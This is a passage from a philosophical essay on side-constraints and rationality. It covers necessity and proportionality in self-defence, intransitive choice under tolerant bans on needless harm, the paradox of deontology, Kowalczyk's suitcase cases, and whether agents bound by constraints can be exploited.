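In the Canadian case *Regina v. Pacific Meat Company Limited et al*, which concerned the slaughter of hogs and cites *Ford v. Wiley*, the comparison of methods worked in the defendant's favour. The judge could not find on the evidence that hogs suffered any less where four others used different methods. Under Britain's *Animal Welfare Act 2006*, courts must consider whether the suffering "could reasonably have been avoided or reduced", whether it was proportionate to a legitimate purpose, and whether a reasonably competent and humane person would have acted in the same way. The Act has no formula for combining these considerations.

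### Necessity and proportionality in self-defence

Philosophers who write about self-defence also distinguish necessity from proportionality. Necessity compares a defensive act with other ways of averting the threat, and proportionality compares the harm the act does with the threat. Lazar's *Necessity in Self-Defense and War* (2012) starts from the strict reading of necessity, a simple view on which a man who can save his life either by killing his attacker or by breaking her leg must break her leg.

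The simple view has a problem when the options are not equally likely to work. Suppose the man has a 90% chance of saving himself if he shoots the attacker dead, and a 50% chance if he disarms her, which would break one of her ribs. If he "can avert" the threat whenever he has some chance of doing so, necessity requires him to disarm her, even if the chance were only 10%. If instead the gentler option must be at least as likely to work, he may kill her even when disarming her has an 85% chance of success. Lazar finds both results implausible.

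On the tolerant reading, the gentler option only has to offer a similar chance of success. International law contains a version of this rule. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires armed forces choosing between targets of similar military value to attack the one where civilians are likely to be harmed least. But Lazar objects that any definition of "similar" will be somewhat arbitrary, and that the same counterexamples will reappear on either side of the threshold it sets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the same kind of doubt about moral theories that require people to achieve only a certain level of good, since it isn't clear how to set that level without being arbitrary.

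Lazar settles on the reading that a harm is necessary if, compared with each less harmful option, it provides enough extra protection to justify the extra harm. In his example, one defence inflicts 10 units of harm and averts 10, while another inflicts 15 and averts 14. The second is more effective, but it is unnecessary because it inflicts five more units of harm to avert four more.

McMahan (2015) independently reached a similar view in *The Limits of Self-Defense*. He imagines that ten murderers are about to kill a hundred people. A third party could kill all ten murderers, which has a 99% chance of saving the hundred, or kill just one, which is certain to save them but would also kill two bystanders. The traditional test favours the second option because it is more likely to succeed and causes three deaths instead of ten. McMahan thinks the third party should kill all ten, accepting the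 1% risk of failure to spare the bystanders.

McMahan treats how much harm a gain can justify as a question of proportionality. In one case, a woman can either kill a would-be murderer and escape unhurt, or disable him painlessly and get a bruise. Since she can certainly disable him, killing him would only spare her the bruise, and it would be disproportionate to kill even a murderer for that. If disabling him would leave her with two broken legs, killing him might be proportionate.

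If necessity requires any extra harm to be worth it compared with a less harmful option, it usually rules out disproportionate harm too. When the defender could choose to do no harm at all, any harm he does must be worth it compared with doing none, which is what proportionality requires. Lazar shows that the two tests can give different results when every option is disproportionate. In his example, someone is about to break the wrist of a man whose foot is on a pressure pad. If the man keeps his foot there, a dart will kill the attacker, and if he lifts it, another dart will put the attacker in hospital for a year. Lifting his foot passes the necessity test, but a year in hospital is still out of proportion to a broken wrist.

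So a builder that deducts points for flattening homes does not need a separate rule against flattening a thousand of them to gain a hundredth of a point, as long as it is free to build nothing, but a builder with only the strict ban does.

### The tolerant reading and circular choices

The tolerant reading is probably closest to what people ordinarily mean by needless harm. If someone could have spared five families by accepting a slightly worse road and didn't, most people would call the harm needless. But a rule against harm that is needless in this sense can give an agent circular preferences, as the invented example of the builder shows.

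Suppose the rule forbids any route if another gives at least 95% of its value with less harm. The builder takes the most valuable route that the rule allows. When only two routes are available, it chooses as follows.

| Routes on offer | 95% of the more valuable one | What the builder does |
|---|---|---|
| A (100) and B (96) | 95 | Takes B, because 96 is enough to rule out A |
| B (96) and C (92) | 91.2 | Takes C, because 92 is enough to rule out B |
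| A (100) and C (92) | 95 | Takes A, because 92 is too low to rule it out |

The builder prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C, so it is as vulnerable to a money pump as the professor with the three contracts. No utility function over the routes fits these preferences, because B's utility would have to be higher than A's, C's higher than B's, and A's higher than C's.

The same cycle arises if the 95% is replaced by any other fraction t between 0 and 1. If three options are worth 1, t and t², and each is less harmful than the one before, the second rules out the first and the third rules out the second, but the third is worth too little to rule out the first. A fixed margin of five points instead of 5% also gives this cycle with the builder's routes. Only the extremes, t = 1 and t = 0, avoid it. If t is 1, the rule is the strict ban. If t is 0, the agent must always do as little harm as possible,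 however badly that serves its end, which is lexical priority for avoiding harm.

The psychologist Amos Tversky studied rules of this form in *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). He describes an employer who cares far more about intelligence than experience but knows that test scores are unreliable. The employer hires the higher-scoring of two applicants if their IQ scores differ by more than three points, and otherwise the more experienced one. This rule can produce a cycle among three applicants, even though it seems sensible. Tversky called such a rule a lexicographic semiorder. It is lexicographic because it considers one feature before another, and a semiorder because it ignores differences below some threshold.

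A tolerant ban on needless harm has the same structure, with road value in place of intelligence and spared homes in place of experience. The project still comes first, and harm matters only when two routes are nearly equal in road value, though the ban may look like a limit on the project.

Tversky tested whether people choose this way. He offered students gambles that ranged from a 7/24 chance of $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of $4.00. The cards showed the chances as sectors of a disc, without numbers, so small differences were hard to judge. From a preliminary session with 18 students, he selected eight who seemed to follow the rule and had them repeat the choices many times over five weeks. Six of the eight had circular preferences, and the result was statistically significant for five of them. One student explained that he went for the higher payoff when two gambles were close and the better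 chance when they were far apart. When Tversky asked if this could make his preferences intransitive, the student said he did not think so but was not sure.

Tversky selected these students because they showed the pattern, so we can't infer from his experiment how common it is. In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober reconsider his data and other evidence, and argue that there is still no unambiguous evidence that individuals have intransitive preferences. Birnbaum (2010) found that very few people show the cycles that a variant of the rule predicts. People may therefore rarely stick to such a rule, but an engineer could still program a machine to follow one exactly.

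### Choosing from the whole menu

The builder can avoid the cycle by comparing all three routes at once instead of two at a time, but it then gives up more than the 5% of value that the rule was meant to allow. The rule forbids A because of B, and B because of C, so the builder takes C, which is worth 8% less than the most valuable route. With fifteen routes, each worth 95% as much as the one before and destroying one home fewer, the rule would forbid all but the last, which is worth less than half as much as the first.

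Manzini and Mariotti (2009), in *Choice by lexicographic semiorders*, propose a procedure that avoids this slide. The agent first removes every option that falls too far below the best one, then applies its next criterion to those left. The best route is worth 100, so the builder removes everything below 95. Only A and B remain, and the builder takes B because it destroys fewer homes. This procedure can pick a single option even when the pairwise choices form a cycle, and the builder never gives up more than 5% of the best route's value.

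But the builder's choice still depends on routes it does not take. If the council withdraws route A, the best remaining route is worth 96, the cut-off drops to 91.2, and the builder switches from B to C. A contractor who wanted to build route B could therefore propose route A as a decoy, and five families would lose their homes as a result.

McMahan's method for choosing among several defences has a related problem. He suggests starting with the least harmful option and comparing it with the others one at a time, replacing it whenever another is better. If the tolerant builder starts with C and considers B next, it keeps C, then replaces C with A. If it considers A before B, it replaces C with A, then A with B. So whether ten families lose their homes or five depends on the order of the comparisons. McMahan recognises that such comparisons may not be transitive, because a factor that matters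 when we compare two options may not matter when we compare either of them with a third. He suspects that other methods have the same difficulty.

One could reasonably reply that a rule against needless harm should depend on the alternatives. A builder that takes route A when B is available refuses to give up four points to spare five homes. It makes no such choice when B is unavailable, so taking A is arguably a different act in the two cases. A utility function could allow for this if outcomes included the routes the builder passed up. But it would then need separate numbers for every possible set of routes, and would do little to explain the builder's behaviour.

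### Three ways to repair the rule

A fixed penalty for each home lost removes the cycle, because the builder ranks every route by a single number. It also makes the rule sensitive to the amount of harm. By contrast, when the best route is worth 100, a tolerant builder will give up five points to spare one home but won't give up six to spare a thousand, which is hard to defend. But a penalty puts harm into the utility function, so a large enough gain will justify any amount of harm, even if the penalty applies only to homes the builder itself demolishes.

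Lazar's version of necessity is a little looser than a fixed rate for trading one harm against another. If we put all harms on one scale, as in his numerical example, a defender who picks the most effective option that passes Lazar's test will always maximise the harm averted minus the harm inflicted. But Lazar describes the trade-off as unstructured, and he leaves the defender some choice among the permissible harms, so a defender who is reluctant to hurt the attacker may pick a gentler, less effective defence.

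An absolute cap also removes the cycle. A builder that may destroy at most five homes will rule out A whether or not B is available. But a cap, like any budget, applies whether or not a harm is needless, and this one would forbid destroying a sixth home even to build a road to a hospital. A total ban on demolition is a cap of zero, so it avoids the cycle too. The cycle is therefore not an objection to side-constraints in general, because it arises only when a rule, like the tolerant one, forbids a harm only if another option is *nearly* as good.

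The builder could instead choose a whole plan in advance and keep to it. Nobody could then charge it to switch from route to route until it was back where it started, because a plan that ends with the same route and less money is worse than a plan to keep the original route. But the builder would no longer decide only on the basis of the options still open. If it chose B when all the routes were available and the council then closed route A, it would pick C if it applied the rule again, but under the plan it would still demolish the five homes along route B.

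The results also depend on how much one counts as a single plan. Suppose the builder must put roads through twenty identical towns and uses Manzini and Mariotti's procedure. If it considers each town separately, it takes route B every time and destroys 100 homes. If it treats all twenty roads as one plan, it can give up 5% of the 2,000 points the roads could be worth in total. It then does the least harm by, for example, taking route B in fifteen towns and route C in five, which destroys 75 homes. The idea of needless harm doesn't settle which approach is correct.

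These results make a ban on needless harm a poor example of a constraint that a rational agent must keep outside its utility function. The strict ban fits into an ordered list of utilities, with the project first and harm second. The priced ban is part of an ordinary utility function. The tolerant ban is the only one that no function over the routes can represent, because it makes the builder's choices circular or dependent on options that look irrelevant. A plain ban on demolishing homes without consent would be a clearer example of a constraint that isn't just a weight in a utility function.

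### Who decides what counts as harm, and as the end

Each reading also needs someone to specify which harms count, and how much. McMahan's example is a victim who can stop a murderer either by breaking his arm or by an act that breaks a bystander's finger. The finger is the smaller injury, but McMahan thinks she should break the arm, because the murderer has made himself liable to harm and the bystander has not. Lazar therefore compares "morally weighted" harms, and notes that the Geneva rule on choosing targets gives weight only to civilians. Steinhoff (2015), in *Self-Defense and the Necessity Condition*, argues that culpable attackers forfeit even certain rights against unnecessary force. A builder that gave no weight to tenants, or to people without title deeds, could obey its ban on needless harm while making them homeless.

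What the agent knows also matters. Lazar prefers to judge necessity by what a reasonable person would conclude from the available evidence, rather than by all the facts. He imagines a man who shoots his attacker, unaware that a hidden button under his desk would raise an impenetrable barrier between them. Judged by all the facts, the killing was unnecessary. But by that standard almost no killing in self-defence would be necessary, because some precisely aimed shot would nearly always disable the attacker without killing her. Lazar's standard seems right, but it could give an agent a reason not to look for gentler options, since finding one would remove its permission to do harm. To prevent this, the available evidence would have to include whatever a reasonable search would have turned up.

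Whether a harm is needless may also depend on what other people can do. In an example from *Necessity and Other-Defence*, a careful driver loses control of his car in a freak accident, and a pedestrian can save himself only by blowing up the car with a grenade. A bystander can and will stop the car with spike strips, which would only injure the driver. Killing the driver is necessary if we consider only the pedestrian's options, but the paper argues that the bystander's option makes it unnecessary. Its reason is that the necessity requirement is meant to spare the driver, no matter who spares him. By the same reasoning, the harm a builder does by destroying homes might be needless if a rival firm was ready to build the same road without destroying any.

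The hardest part of judging whether a harm is needless is specifying its aim. *Necessity and Other-Defence* holds that necessity minimises the harm done in pursuit of a particular aim but does not determine which aim to pursue. How one describes the aim can therefore decide the case. On the standard view, killing an attacker to save someone is unnecessary only if there is another way to save the same person from the same threat. Oberman's *Killing and Rescuing* argues that it can also be unnecessary if one could save different people from a different threat. This would make far more killing unnecessary, because poverty and disease are so widespread that there are many peaceful ways to save a life.

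An agent could make a harm count as necessary by describing its end very precisely. The farmer in *Ford v. Wiley* had a painless alternative if he wanted cattle that could not gore each other, but not if he wanted cattle without horns. Similarly, a builder with three possible routes has only one to consider if the end is "the road along route A" rather than "a good road".

In the extreme case, the harm is itself the goal. If a builder wants to demolish houses for the sake of it, no less harmful option serves that goal equally well, so the strict ban never forbids it anything. A tolerant ban with a 5% margin, applied once to the whole menu, would make it spare about one house in twenty. To restrain such a builder, we would need a penalty or a cap that did not depend on what it wanted, or a court that could rule its purpose illegitimate.

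## Whether it is irrational to refuse one violation that would prevent several

A builder who accepts a plain ban on demolishing homes without consent will not flatten five houses to stop a rival from flattening twenty. Nozick defended limits of this kind, but he also asked whether accepting them might be irrational. His worry was that if violations of people's rights are so bad, surely we should aim for as few as possible.

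Philosophers call this puzzle the paradox of deontology, and Samuel Scheffler gave it its best-known form. Scheffler (1985) used the term "agent-centred restrictions" for limits that it can be wrong to violate even when doing so would minimise violations of those same limits, and he saw "a distinct air of paradox" around moral views that include them. Hogan (2010), in *Deontology, Rationality, and Agent-Centered Restrictions*, describes the stronger charge that these restrictions make deontological theories inconsistent on their own terms.

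Refusing to kill one person to prevent several killings is not strictly contradictory, since deontologists never claimed that people must maximise overall obedience to the rule against killing. The refusal is paradoxical only if whatever makes killing wrong also gives everyone a reason to reduce the number of killings by any available means. Not everything people care about works this way, though the assumption is tempting. For example, someone who values loyalty need not betray a friend to prevent two strangers from betraying theirs.

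The puzzle also has to involve harms of the same kind. Otsuka's *Are deontological constraints irrational?* (2011) gives the example of sending a worker to certain death to repair a fault that is interrupting a World Cup broadcast for a billion viewers. Deontologists would forbid this, but so could a utilitarian who thought that trivial pleasures never add up to more than a serious harm, so the case doesn't isolate what is distinctive about constraints. The case of killing one person to prevent five killings does, because refusing leads to more harms of the same kind.

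### Why the numbers might not settle it

Nozick's own answer, the separateness of persons, doesn't explain why the agent should spare the one and let the five die. He argued that saving the five does nothing to compensate the one who is killed. But the five are separate people too, and nothing compensates them for being murdered.

Frances Kamm answers by appealing to people's status. On her view, how inviolable people are depends on what others may permissibly do to them, not on what happens to them. If it were permissible to kill one person to prevent five killings, everybody would be less inviolable, including the five. If it is forbidden, the five are murdered, which is terrible, but they still have the higher status. Bruns (2021) develops a related view that gives our moral standing priority over what might happen to us.

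Critics have replied that a rule allowing the killing would give people a different kind of high status, because it would make them more worth saving. It isn't obvious why being inviolable should matter more than that, especially to the five. Kamm's account does remove the apparent paradox, since an agent can respect a status without trying to reduce how often others fail to respect it. But it doesn't show that people have this status.

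The third common answer is that constraints give agent-relative reasons, so each person has a special responsibility for their own actions. On the ordinary intuition, as Hurley (2013) describes it in *Paradox of Deontology*, you are under the same obligation as the other two would-be violators, and preventing their violations doesn't justify your own. Agent-relative reasons explain this intuition, but critics think they make the agent seem preoccupied with its own innocence.

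### What an onlooker should hope for

The philosopher Richard Chappell's newer version of the paradox starts from what onlookers should want. In *No-one can reasonably want others to successfully follow it*, a summary of his 2025 paper, he distinguishes two kinds of deontology. According to quiet deontology, a constraint matters only to the agent it binds, so onlookers should hope the agent breaks it whenever that would be for the best. According to robust deontology, onlookers should generally hope the agent keeps it.

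Chappell thinks deontologists have good reasons to prefer the robust view. If human dignity forbids using someone as a mere means, it would be absurd for a committed deontologist to be privately glad when someone is used that way. The quiet view also makes morality regrettable, because it gives everyone reason to wish that other people would not do what is right.

In *The Cost of Constraints* (2021), Chappell sets out four outcomes to compare. Five murderers are each about to kill a different victim, and a man called Protagonist may be able to stop them by killing someone else. Chappell then argues that the robust view is untenable.

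- Five Killings: Protagonist does nothing, and the five murders go ahead.
- One Killing to Prevent Five: Protagonist kills one person, and the other five survive.
- Failed Prevention: Protagonist kills one person to save the five, but the murderers kill them anyway.
- Six Killings: Protagonist kills one person for fun, and the five murders go ahead.

Suppose, for illustration, that an onlooker counts each ordinary murder as −1. Five Killings then scores −5 and Six Killings −6. A robust deontologist prefers that Protagonist do nothing, so One Killing to Prevent Five must score below −5. Failed Prevention must score −6 or higher, because the same people die as in Six Killings and Protagonist at least meant well. Failed Prevention is therefore less than one point worse than One Killing to Prevent Five, even though five more people are murdered. So once Protagonist has killed his victim, a robust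 deontologist can hardly care whether the other five live.

Chappell's published version reaches the same result from the weaker assumption that a neutral onlooker is merely permitted to prefer Five Killings over One Killing to Prevent Five.

Kieran Setiya had already defended the robust ranking. He argued that if five people will die unless somebody wrongly kills a sixth, then "the damage has been done", and killing the sixth only makes things worse. Chappell replies that, if so, little is gained by saving the five. He thinks that can't be right, and it is hard to disagree.

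A robust deontologist could instead deny that all these preferences fit on one scale. Protagonist's crime might count heavily in comparing two outcomes if only one contains it, but not count if both do. The ranking of the four outcomes would still have no cycles, but the strengths of preference between neighbouring outcomes would no longer add up to the strengths between outcomes further apart. Perea found that expected utility requires them to add up, so a deontologist who replies this way would have to give up expected utility but would still avoid circular preferences.

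A reader of Chappell's 2021 post who believed in side-constraints responded differently, by distinguishing how bad a situation is from how much wrongdoing it contains. The reader thought Five Killings was the worse outcome, but that Protagonist would still act wrongly by killing someone to avoid it. When asked what to hope for, the reader hoped that nobody would commit murder, and that if the five murderers had already acted, something like a meteor would block them. The reader preferred the outcome with fewer deaths only when forced to choose between the two. Chappell replied that this concedes most of the argument, and asked why Protagonist should care that killing is "wrong" if everyone rightly wants Protagonist to do it.

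The reader's position is a form of quiet deontology, and it avoids the contradiction. An agent can have a duty that nobody else wants it to fulfil, though this may be odd. For example, a defence lawyer ought to do her best for her client even if everyone else in the courtroom hopes she loses. Admittedly, her duty is part of a system that works better for people overall, and a quiet deontologist can't always say the same about constraints. But Chappell's argument is about what onlookers should want, so it doesn't show that the preferences of an agent with a side-constraint are inconsistent.

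Chappell himself recommends keeping rules against violating rights, for the instrumental reason that people who calculate whether a violation would be worthwhile often get it wrong. One commenter on his summary pointed out that quiet deontologists can use the same fact to explain why they argue against consequentialism in public, and Chappell broadly agreed. So both sides could want fallible agents to have much the same constraints. They disagree about cases where an agent somehow knows that a violation would turn out for the best.

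### Violating once to avoid violating more often later

The appeal to agent-relative reasons seems to fail when the same agent would commit all the violations. If what matters is that *I* don't kill, then five killings by me are presumably worse than one. Johnson's *The Intrapersonal Paradox of Deontology* (2019) is about this problem. A common response is to make the constraint relative to time as well, so that each agent has a special responsibility for what it does *now*.

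Cote (2021), in *A Diachronic Consistency Argument for Minimizing One's Own Rights Violations*, argues that agents should violate some rights now if that is the only way to stop themselves from violating more later, provided the later violations are at least as serious. He derives this duty from widely accepted requirements of consistency over time. But he concedes that you may not kill an innocent person even if it is the only way to stop someone else from killing five, so his conclusion does not apply to Nozick's original case. It would turn a side-constraint into something closer to a goal of minimising one's own violations, though not everyone's.

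The builder's case shows why consistency might matter. The builder expects to give in to pressure and demolish three homes next year unless it demolishes one now. If it had to choose today between a plan to demolish one home and a plan to demolish three, it would choose the first. But if it refuses now and gives in next year, it will have carried out the second.

But the builder also has a third plan, which is to demolish nothing now and nothing next year. As long as next year's demolitions are up to the builder, the obvious advice is not to do them. A builder that destroys a family's home because it can't trust itself makes that family suffer for the builder's weakness. It would do better to look for another way to bind itself, such as signing a contract with a ruinous penalty for demolition.

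Cote's conclusion is more plausible when no later choice remains. Suppose the builder has already set timed charges under five homes and can reach the cable only by knocking down a sixth. If it does nothing, it will have destroyed five homes instead of one, and resolving to behave better won't save them. A constraint on present acts still protects the sixth home. Steuwer's *Constraints, you, and your victims* defends this kind of refusal by appeal to the relation between an agent and the people it would harm. The sixth owner has a claim against the builder, and presumably that claim is no weaker because the builder has put other people in danger. Steuwer argues that this also answers the charge that the agent is too concerned with itself, because its attention is on the victim instead of its own record.

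It is hard to say whether the charges of irrationality are correct. If the builder ever aimed to minimise its own demolitions, refusing to demolish the sixth house defeats that aim. But if its constraint has always applied to each act separately, refusing doesn't go against any earlier plan, so the refusal is consistent, though it may still be wrong.

### Three people in suitcases

Consistency over time is a more serious problem for constraints that have an exception for acts in everyone's interest. *People in Suitcases* (Kowalczyk 2022) shows this with a case in which A, B and C are each trapped in a suitcase. A runaway trolley is heading for two of the suitcases, and the third is on a footbridge above the track. Someone has shuffled the suitcases, so nobody knows who is where. You can save the two people on the track only by pushing a lever that topples the third suitcase onto it, which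 stops the trolley but kills the person inside.

If you do nothing, two of the three people die, so each has a 2/3 chance of death. If you push the suitcase, one dies, so each has a 1/3 chance. Pushing therefore improves each person's prospects. But if everyone knew that A was on the footbridge, pushing would be bad for A, and most deontologists would forbid it.

Kowalczyk uses the term "ex-ante deontology" for the view that you should push only when nobody knows who is where. It lets you do harm when this gives everyone a better prospect than the alternatives, and otherwise keeps the constraint. This looks like a sensible compromise, and it fits Nozick's complaint that the person who suffers gets no compensating benefit. Before anyone knows who is on the footbridge, everyone gets a better chance of survival in return for the risk of being pushed.

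In Kowalczyk's Case One, it is noon and the lever is rusty. To topple the suitcase, you have to push from now until the trolley arrives at 13:15. By 13:00, everyone will have looked out of their suitcases, and you will know who is where. If you stop then, the person on the footbridge will realise what nearly happened and be mildly traumatised.

An ex-ante deontologist starts pushing at noon, because this seems to cut everyone's risk from 2/3 to 1/3. At 13:00 she sees that A is on the footbridge. Pushing is no longer in A's interest, so she stops. Two people die, just as they would have if she had walked away at noon, and A is traumatised for nothing. The result is the same whoever is on the footbridge, and she could have predicted it.

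Kowalczyk says this breaks a principle he calls Sequential Pareto, under which you may not follow a course of action if another available one is certain to have the same outcome except that someone is better off.

The ex-ante deontologist in this example is a naive chooser, meaning she follows whatever plan looks best at the moment without asking whether she will carry it out. A sophisticated chooser first predicts what she will do later and takes that as given. In Case One, she knows that she would stop at 13:00. Each person therefore has a 2/3 chance of death whether she starts pushing or walks away, but the remaining 1/3 is a chance of trauma if she starts and a chance of surviving unharmed if she walks away, so she walks away.

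Looking ahead solves Case One but fails in Case Two, where the lever works instantly. You can push the lever at noon, or wait until 13:00 and decide once you know who is where. If you push it at noon, the two survivors will hear the dying person scream for an extra hour, which will mildly traumatise them.

The best plan for everyone is to wait and push at 13:00. But the sophisticated chooser knows that by then she will know whom she would be killing, and will refuse. So if she waits, each person has a 2/3 chance of death. If she pushes at noon, each has a 1/3 chance of death and a 2/3 chance of mild trauma, so she pushes at noon. One person dies, and the other two suffer trauma that they would have avoided if she had pushed an hour later. She has also made them suffer it so that she can avoid learning something relevant, as Ronnie would with his machine.

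One could object that waiting and then pushing isn't an option for a conscientious person, since she won't push at 13:00. Kowalczyk answers that nothing outside her prevents it. That seems fair, because otherwise any agent could excuse a bad result by citing its own unwillingness to do better. He also argues that compromises by Setiya and Caspar Hare, which merely permit some of the choices that ex-ante deontology requires, allow the same pointless trauma.

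### Sticking to the plan

The philosopher Edward McClennen defended a third approach, called resolute choice. A resolute chooser adopts the best plan and carries it out, even if she would not have chosen a later step on its own. In Case Two, she waits until 13:00, sees who is on the footbridge, and pushes anyway, because at noon this plan was in everyone's interest.

The table assumes that each agent is willing to push before knowing who is where, except for one that never pushes at all.

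| Agent | Result in Case One | Result in Case Two |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Two die, one is traumatised | Two die |
| Sophisticated | Two die | One dies, two are traumatised |
| Resolute | One dies | One dies |
| Never pushes | Two die | Two die |

The resolute agent clearly does best by these measures, but philosophers have long disputed whether resoluteness is rational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) illustrates the dispute with Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars if at midnight you intend to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin would make you ill for a day, and you would have the money before it was time to drink. Since you would then have no reason to drink, you may be unable to form the intention. McClennen and David Gauthier think that a rational person can form it and then drinks the toxin. Many people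 find it absurd to make yourself ill for a day when you already have the money.

Resoluteness can also commit an agent to doing harm. The encyclopedia describes John Broome's version of the story of God telling Abraham to sacrifice his son Isaac. Abraham has a preferential gap between obeying God and saving Isaac. He sets out but turns back at the foot of the mountain, which is worse than never having left because he has damaged his son's trust for nothing. Sticking to his plan would have avoided this pointless loss, but he would have killed Isaac. EJT's policy of never taking an option worse than one already turned down would also have him kill Isaac. The policy protects an agent well enough when the choice is between an egg and an album, but most people would want Abraham to turn back.

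In the suitcase cases, resolute deontology makes what you may do depend on the past. Judith Jarvis Thomson once defended a similar view, on which you could kill the one if it had once been to everyone's advantage that you would later do so, and nothing had changed except that you now knew who the one would be. Kowalczyk objects with a case in which you foresaw the emergency in 1990 and, when it happens in 2020, can see who is in each suitcase. You must push if in 1990 you foresaw everything except who would be on the footbridge, but you may not push if you foresaw that too. It is hard to believe that whether someone lives should depend on such a detail of a thirty-year-old prediction.

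It is also unclear how far back one should look. Almost any killing that would save more people might have been in everyone's interest at some earlier time, when nobody knew who would be killed and who would be saved. If that is enough to permit the killing, we can no longer trust the intuition that it is wrong to push a known person off a bridge to save others, an intuition that leads many people to accept constraints.

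### The cost of never pushing

An agent that never topples the suitcase, whether or not it knows who is inside, avoids the problems in both cases because it has no plan to abandon and no reason to avoid information. But it lets two people die when it could have let only one die, so in a hundred such emergencies, a hundred more people would die. Before they knew where they were, A, B and C would all prefer an agent that topples the suitcase.

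This undermines part of Nozick's case, since the agent can't explain its refusal by saying that pushing would sacrifice one person's prospects for the sake of the others'. Cote's thesis *Measuring Freedom, and its Value* (2021) concludes more generally that giving rights absolute priority under uncertainty undermines the reasons for giving them that priority.

Kowalczyk argues that even this agent becomes inconsistent if it is willing to help people one at a time. He adds a second trolley, track and footbridge, where the three suitcases contain only sand. You can move A to the matching suitcase there, but this also topples the suitcase on the second footbridge, which stops the second trolley. A then dies only if she started on the footbridge, so her risk falls from 2/3 to 1/3, and nobody else's changes. It seems right to move her, much as a surgeon may perform a risky operation on an unconscious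 patient who would otherwise face a greater risk.

The same reasoning favours moving B as well, and then C. But moving all three has the same effect as toppling the suitcase in the original case, which the agent refuses to do. So it prefers moving A to moving nobody, moving A and B to moving A, moving all three to moving A and B, and moving nobody to moving all three.

Kowalczyk turns this cycle into a loss with a timer that offers these options one after another.

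| Time at which you stop the timer | People moved |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | Nobody, and the survivor is mildly traumatised |
| 12:30 | A, B and C |
| 13:00 | A and B |
| 13:30 | A |
| Never | Nobody |

At 13:30 the agent would stop the timer to help A. Knowing this, it would stop the timer at 13:00 to help B, and at 12:30 to help C. At noon it therefore has to choose between stopping the timer immediately and moving all three, and its constraint makes it stop the timer. Two people die and the survivor is traumatised, although nobody would have been traumatised if the agent had let the timer run out.

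The agent can escape by refusing to move even A. Kowalczyk thinks this would be a kind of fetishism about causes, since the agent couldn't claim to be refusing for A's sake. This is his best point against an unconditional ban, but it has less force against a ban on harming people *without their consent*. A's agreement to be moved would lift that constraint, and so would all three people's agreement to the original plan, made before they know who is where. It then matters whether the person on the footbridge can withdraw consent at 13:00. If so, the agent is back in Case One. If not, the promise among the three people gives the agent a reason to go through with the plan, beyond its own past intentions. When nobody can be asked, the agent still has to choose between its ban and the patient's interests.

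*A Paradox for Weak Deontology* (2009) describes a related conflict, in which two acts are each wrong but doing both is permissible. Suppose one lever takes a point of well-being from Ann and gives Ben two, while another takes a point from Ben and gives Ann two. An agent that won't harm one person to give another a somewhat larger benefit pulls neither lever, although pulling both would leave Ann and Ben each a point better off. The agent can avoid this by judging the two acts as a single plan, but it then needs a principle for deciding which acts to judge together.

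These problems can arise without uncertainty. Many deontologists would allow killing someone who is about to die anyway if it saves another person and makes nobody worse off. In Kowalczyk's Shuffle Case, A, B and C change places every hour, so that A is on the footbridge first, then B, then C, then A again. Everyone can see who is there. You can wait, topple whoever is on the footbridge, or leave, which stops the shuffling and lets the two people on the track die.

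If the agent waits until the end, B and C die. Toppling C is better, because C dies either way and B lives. Leaving while C is on the footbridge is better still by the agent's standards, because A and B then die but the agent kills nobody. Toppling B an hour earlier is better than that, because B dies either way and A lives. The comparisons continue back to the start, where the agent prefers leaving while A is on the footbridge to toppling A. But leaving that early traumatises A, so waiting until the end is better, and the ranking forms a cycle. Reasoning backwards, the agent leaves immediately. B and C die, as they would have if it had waited, and A is traumatised.

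An agent whose ban on killing has no exception for people who are already doomed also avoids this cycle. It waits and lets B die, even though it could have saved him by killing C, who was going to die anyway.

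## Whether a constrained agent can be exploited, or would remove its own constraint

In the suitcase cases, most of the agents that lost something for nothing had bans with exceptions. Suppose instead that a utilitarian agent has one absolute ban. It tries to bring about as much welfare as it can, but it will never kill anyone with its bare hands. Could a trader run a money pump on this agent?

A ban on killing with bare hands doesn't make an agent exploitable if it works as a filter, removing the banned options before the agent ranks the rest. The agent then chooses exactly as an ordinary utilitarian would if it were physically unable to kill that way. People can't fly, and nobody can pump money out of them for that reason alone. Any series of trades that pumped money out of the agent with the ban would also pump money out of an ordinary maximiser with the same limited options, and a maximiser's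 consistent ranking protects it from such trades.

This argument assumes that the ban removes the same acts every time. A tolerant ban on needless harm doesn't, because whether it forbids an act depends on the alternatives. A ban that applies only above some level of risk doesn't either, because new information can push an act over the threshold. That is why Ronnie, with his hundred-setting machine, was better off refusing to learn more. The agent also has to foresee its own refusals. A builder that pays a deposit on bulldozers for route A and then refuses to use them loses the deposit because it planned badly.

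### Lost gains, purchases and extortion

A ban can still lower an agent's score. The builder that won't demolish homes without consent gives up eight points by taking route C instead of route A, but nobody has tricked it, and it has done as well as it can by its own standards. This would be exploitation only if someone's involvement left the builder worse off than it would have been without them.

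| What happens | Builder's result | Result if nobody else had turned up |
|---|---|---|
| The builder takes route C | 92 | 92 |
| A contractor clears route B for a fee of 3 points | 93 | 92 |
| Someone blocks route C and charges 10 points to unblock it | 82 | 92 |

The contractor makes money because of the ban, since without it the builder would clear route B itself. But the builder also gains a point from the deal. The builder is like someone who pays for water delivery because their religion forbids carrying water.

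The person blocking route C is more of a problem. Suppose he puts an occupied cabin across the route and offers to remove it for 10 points. A builder without the ban would knock the cabin down, so he would only try this on a builder with the ban, and he can come back with another cabin next week. Paying is the builder's best permitted option if it would otherwise build nothing, so this isn't strictly a money pump. But an adversary can easily set up situations in which the builder pays and gets nothing new, which is the kind of damage that makes people worry about money pumps. A builder that owned no bulldozers would have the same trouble, so a ban is like having fewer options, but that is a weakness when other people know about it.

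The builder can partly protect itself by widening or narrowing the ban. It could refuse to pay others to demolish homes, but it would lose the one point it gained from the contractor. The contractor might then sell it cleared land through a chain of companies, and the builder would have to decide how far back to trace the sale. It could also make an exception for cabins built purely to extort it. But then it must judge what counts as extortion, and a clever enough adversary could probably find an offer that it misjudges, as it could with an agent that has no bans.

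### Threats

A stranger tells the utilitarian that he has cursed it, and that tomorrow it will kill someone with its bare hands unless it pays him to lift the curse. If the ban on killing is a filter, the utilitarian can keep its money, because tomorrow it will decide not to kill anyone.

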